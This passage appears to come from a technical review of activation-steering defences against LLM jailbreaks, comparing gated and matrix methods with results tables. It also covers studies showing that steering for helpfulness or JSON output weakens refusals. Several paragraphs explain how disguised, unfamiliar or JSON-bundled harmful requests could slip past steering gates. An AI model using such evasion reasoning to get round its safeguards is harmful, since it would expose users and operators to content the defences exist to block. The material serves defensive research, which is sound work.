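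Fitting this took only 5 to 15 harmful requests that each model had answered, plus equal numbers of the other two kinds. The test used seven published attacks. The table also gives results on harmless questions, many with alarming words, and a judged win rate against the unsteered model on everyday instructions. The attack averages are recalculated from the results for each attack, because the paper's printed average for unsteered Llama does not match them.

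| Model | Method | Attacks not refused | Harmless questions answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 55.4% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| | CAST | 36.6% | 95.0% | 37.7% |
| | AdaSteer | 8.1% | 97.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No steering | 58.6% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| | CAST | 58.0% | 95.6% | 47.9% |
| | AdaSteer | 8.3% | 91.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 69.7% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
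| | CAST | 65.9% | 82.0% | 50.3% |
| | AdaSteer | 14.1% | 92.8% | 48.3% |

AdaSteer stopped most of the attacks, and Qwen was the only model that answered fewer harmless questions. AdaSteer needs the compliance push to keep models answering harmless questions. Without it, Llama answered only 74.4% of them, while its resistance to attacks hardly changed. On Gemma, removing the push lowered the share of attacks that the model did not refuse to 7.9% but cut the win rate to 33.1%.

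The win rate is the only measure of capability here, so the results don't measure mathematical ability or knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tuned the method on four other published jailbreaks, which came from the same collection as one of the seven test attacks. The word "adaptive" in the paper's title describes the defence. The attacks were fixed sets of prompts, and the paper reports no test in which an attacker searched for prompts that work against the steered model.

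### A matrix that leaves harmless prompts alone

AlphaSteer, the matrix method from Sheng and colleagues, needs no threshold, because its matrix $\Delta$ gives harmless prompts almost no push. To find the directions that those prompts hardly use, Sheng and colleagues put their states in the columns of a matrix $H$ and take the eigenvectors of $HH^\top$ with the smallest eigenvalues. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the projection $P = UU^\top$ removes everything except what lies along them. They then fit a matrix $M$ by least squares, with a penalty on large entries, so that

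$$MPh \approx v_{\text{refusal}} \quad\text{for harmful prompts},$$

and set $\Delta = MP$.

AlphaSteer can also miss a harmful request by steering too weakly, if the disguise leaves little of the state outside the directions that harmless prompts use. Suppose the state had two coordinates and harmless prompts used only the first. If a plain harmful request at (2, 3) received the full refusal vector because its second coordinate is 3, a disguised one at (4, 1) would receive a third of that vector.

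Six of the seven attacks in its test also appear in AdaSteer's. The harmless questions are those of XSTest.

| Model | Method | Attacks not refused | Harmless questions answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 50.6% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| | Constant refusal vector | 0.0% | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| | CAST | 16.9% | 90.0% | 31.1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 7.3% | 91.2% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No steering | 79.4% | 97.2% | 50.0% |
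| | Constant refusal vector | 0.0% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| | CAST | 32.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |
| | AlphaSteer | 2.7% | 95.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 75.3% | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| | Constant refusal vector | 0.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| | CAST | 27.0% | 76.4% | 24.7% |
| | AlphaSteer | 1.9% | 79.2% | 48.5% |

Constant steering stopped practically every attack, so the push was strong enough even for disguised requests. But it made the model almost useless on two of the three rows for harmless questions, and the steered model lost nearly every comparison on everyday instructions. AlphaSteer kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness. Its accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model's, whereas the constant vector reduced Qwen's from 96% to 1%.

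CAST's results under attack differ so much between the two studies that reading only one would mislead an operator. On Gemma, CAST stopped few attacks in the AdaSteer test and left the win rate intact. In the AlphaSteer test, it stopped most attacks, but the win rate fell to 24.7%. The pattern was the same on Qwen. The attack prompts were not identical, but a likely explanation is that the gate rarely opened in the AdaSteer test and opened too often in the AlphaSteer test.

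Sheng and colleagues report no attack developed against the steered model either. Some of the seven methods can search for a prompt that works, but an attacker who searches against the unsteered model learns nothing about the gate. The low rates in both tables therefore apply to users who copy known jailbreaks, and a user who can query the steered model many times may succeed more often.

### Measuring refusal instead of harm

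*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of gate error in one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. CAST's threshold marked many mathematics questions for steering, which is consistent with the collapse that Sheng and colleagues reported. A second gate, which compares each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples, left many harmful prompts unsteered. Those prompts came from two standard collections in which most requests state their harmful aim openly, so a gate can miss even an undisguised request if it comes from an unfamiliar source.

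Their own gate averages the cosine similarity between the prompt's state and the refusal vector over all $L$ layers:

$$s(x) = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\bigl(h_l(x), v_l^{\text{refusal}}\bigr).$$

The gate opens when $s$ is above zero, so there is no threshold to tune. In the comparison, this boundary was more consistent across harmful and harmless prompts than the other two boundaries.

The weakness is that $s$ measures whether the model already leans towards refusal. A jailbreak that moves the state away from refusal therefore also closes this gate, whereas AdaSteer responds to the same movement by pushing harder. This matters less for Kwon and colleagues, because much of their aim is to improve refusals the model would give anyway. Once the gate opens, a schedule weakens the push towards refusal over the response and strengthens a second push towards explanations and safe alternatives.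 A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the refusal push is at half its initial strength and the second push is at one and a half times its initial strength.

### A floor under the assistant persona

All of these methods set the gate or the strength from the prompt, so they cannot react if the response goes wrong later. A token-level gate can react, but Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested theirs on toxic text, not on compliance with harmful requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a token-level rule to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply.

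The axis $v$ is a direction that separates the model's usual assistant manner from the other characters it can play. The method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for the state's component along it:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0).$$

Like MERA, the rule applies the smallest push that reaches the threshold and leaves tokens already past it unchanged. It ran at every token in eight layers of Qwen3 32B (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71 of 80).

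The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses, some in the assistant's voice and some in character. This is also about the average for ordinary assistant responses, so many of those must fall below it. The rule therefore steers some harmless text, which a closed gate would not, but the pushes should be small.

On 1,100 persona jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the unsteered models, so about a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

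The researchers report no results on an over-refusal benchmark or against an attacker adapted to the cap. When they steered constantly along the axis instead, models mostly redirected the conversation to a harmless answer, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. This suggests over-refusal might be mild, but doesn't measure it.

The axis is also an imperfect sign of danger. In a separate test on conversations with assigned roles, a response's position on the axis correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. A jailbreak might not trigger the cap if the model keeps its assistant manner.

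### A gate that closes on unfamiliar prompts

A gate can also turn steering off when a prompt does not resemble the data used to build the steering vector, as in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026).

They store the states $h_i^+$ of desired examples and $h_j^-$ of undesired ones. For a new prompt with state $x$, they calculate an unfamiliarity score

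$$u(x) = -\log\left[\sum_j a_j\, e^{-d(x,h_j^-)^2/2b}\ \sum_i c_i\, e^{-d(x,h_i^+)^2/2b}\right],$$

where $d$ is the angle between two states, $b$ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance, and the weights $a_j$ and $c_i$ come from fitting the steering method. If $q$ is the share of reference prompts with a lower score, the gate is

$$g = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1-q}{1-p}\right\}.$$

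With $p = 0.9$, a prompt less familiar than 95% of the reference prompts receives half the steering strength, and one less familiar than all of them receives none. The software computes $g$ at the last prompt token and uses that value for the whole response. On prompts like the reference set, this gate would reduce the steering strength by about 5% on average.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised the combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 43.0% to 68.1%, while accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K stayed close to the unsteered model's. Accuracy fell much more with several rival methods. A simpler version of the gate, based on distance to the nearest undesired examples, also protected accuracy when added to three other steering methods, but it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points across the four methods tested.

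The argument for closing the gate on unfamiliar prompts is that a vector fitted to one kind of prompt has unpredictable effects on others. A check for familiarity might have prevented mistakes such as CAST's refusal of mathematics problems. When the aim is truthfulness or style, a closed gate does little harm, since the user gets the model's normal answer.

The argument against it is that when refusal depends on steering, an unfamiliar attack may switch off the defence even if the attacker doesn't know that a gate exists. In the invented example, compliance would return to 40%. How often this would happen is unknown, because Dalili and colleagues tested truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity, and their main experiments include no jailbreaks.

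Reversing the gate, so that unfamiliar prompts always receive the refusal push, would block unusual attacks but also unusual harmless requests, such as those in a rare language. It might be better to use the score to send unfamiliar prompts to a separate check. Adding known jailbreaks to the stored examples would also help, but only against attacks that resemble them.

### When steering for a harmless goal weakens refusal

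Steering can also create the weakness that a jailbreak exploits. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who wants a model to be more helpful or to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They built a vector for each goal from harmless prompts and steered every request.

Compliance steering lowered Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0%, but it also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. Steering Llama 2 7B towards JSON raised the rate of valid output from 61% to 74% and the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

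Xiong and colleagues ran automated attacks that revise their prompts based on the steered model's answers, which the defensive studies did not do. The attacker did not control the steering or have access to the model's internal states. On Llama 2 7B, the strongest attack succeeded on 77% of 400 requests without steering, 95% with compliance steering and 88.75% with JSON steering. Two other attacks also became more effective with steering, but they were tested on only 50 requests, so JSON steering's increases of 4 and 6 points amount to two and three extra successes.

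Tests on plain requests can miss this damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) applied five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models largely kept their general abilities and still refused plain harmful requests, but became substantially easier to jailbreak, even with steering designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

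The likely cause is overlap between the steering vector and the directions that the model uses for refusal. If a refusal depends on a score $\langle w,h\rangle$, adding $\alpha v$ changes that score by $\alpha\langle w,v\rangle$, whatever the vector was meant to do. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vectors for ordinary traits in six models. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in its effect on one kind of attack. In the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, it explained almost none.

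Removing the known refusal direction from a steering vector helps only partly. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) instead learn which direction $\hat r$ to remove, giving $v^* = v - \hat r\hat r^\top v$. They choose $\hat r$ to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting false refusals and changes to the vector's intended effect. The table shows average attack success over three steered traits and seven test conditions, including plain requests.

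| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original effect on the trait. They also held up against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. Refusals of borderline harmless questions rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector. The correction changes the vector itself, so it applies wherever and whenever the operator steers.

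None of these four studies tested whether a gate limits the damage. In principle it should, because the model's normal refusals still apply when the gate stays closed. If a gate for compliance steering opened on 10% of plain harmful requests, Llama 3's rate would fall from 38.5% to $0.1\times 38.5 + 0.9\times 2 \approx 5.7\%$, where 2% is the rate with the gate closed. The dangerous mistake for this gate is opening on a harmful request, which is the opposite of the dangerous mistake for a refusal gate. An attacker may be able to cause it by also asking for JSON in a harmful request, which would open a gate designed for JSON requests.

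The gate of Dalili and colleagues looks much better in this role. If an unusual attack closes it, the model runs unsteered, so steering no longer weakens its refusals. Timing might help too, because Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the response, where a refusal usually begins. Leaving those tokens unsteered might preserve more refusals, though this would suit a trait such as politeness better than JSON output, which has to start with the first token.
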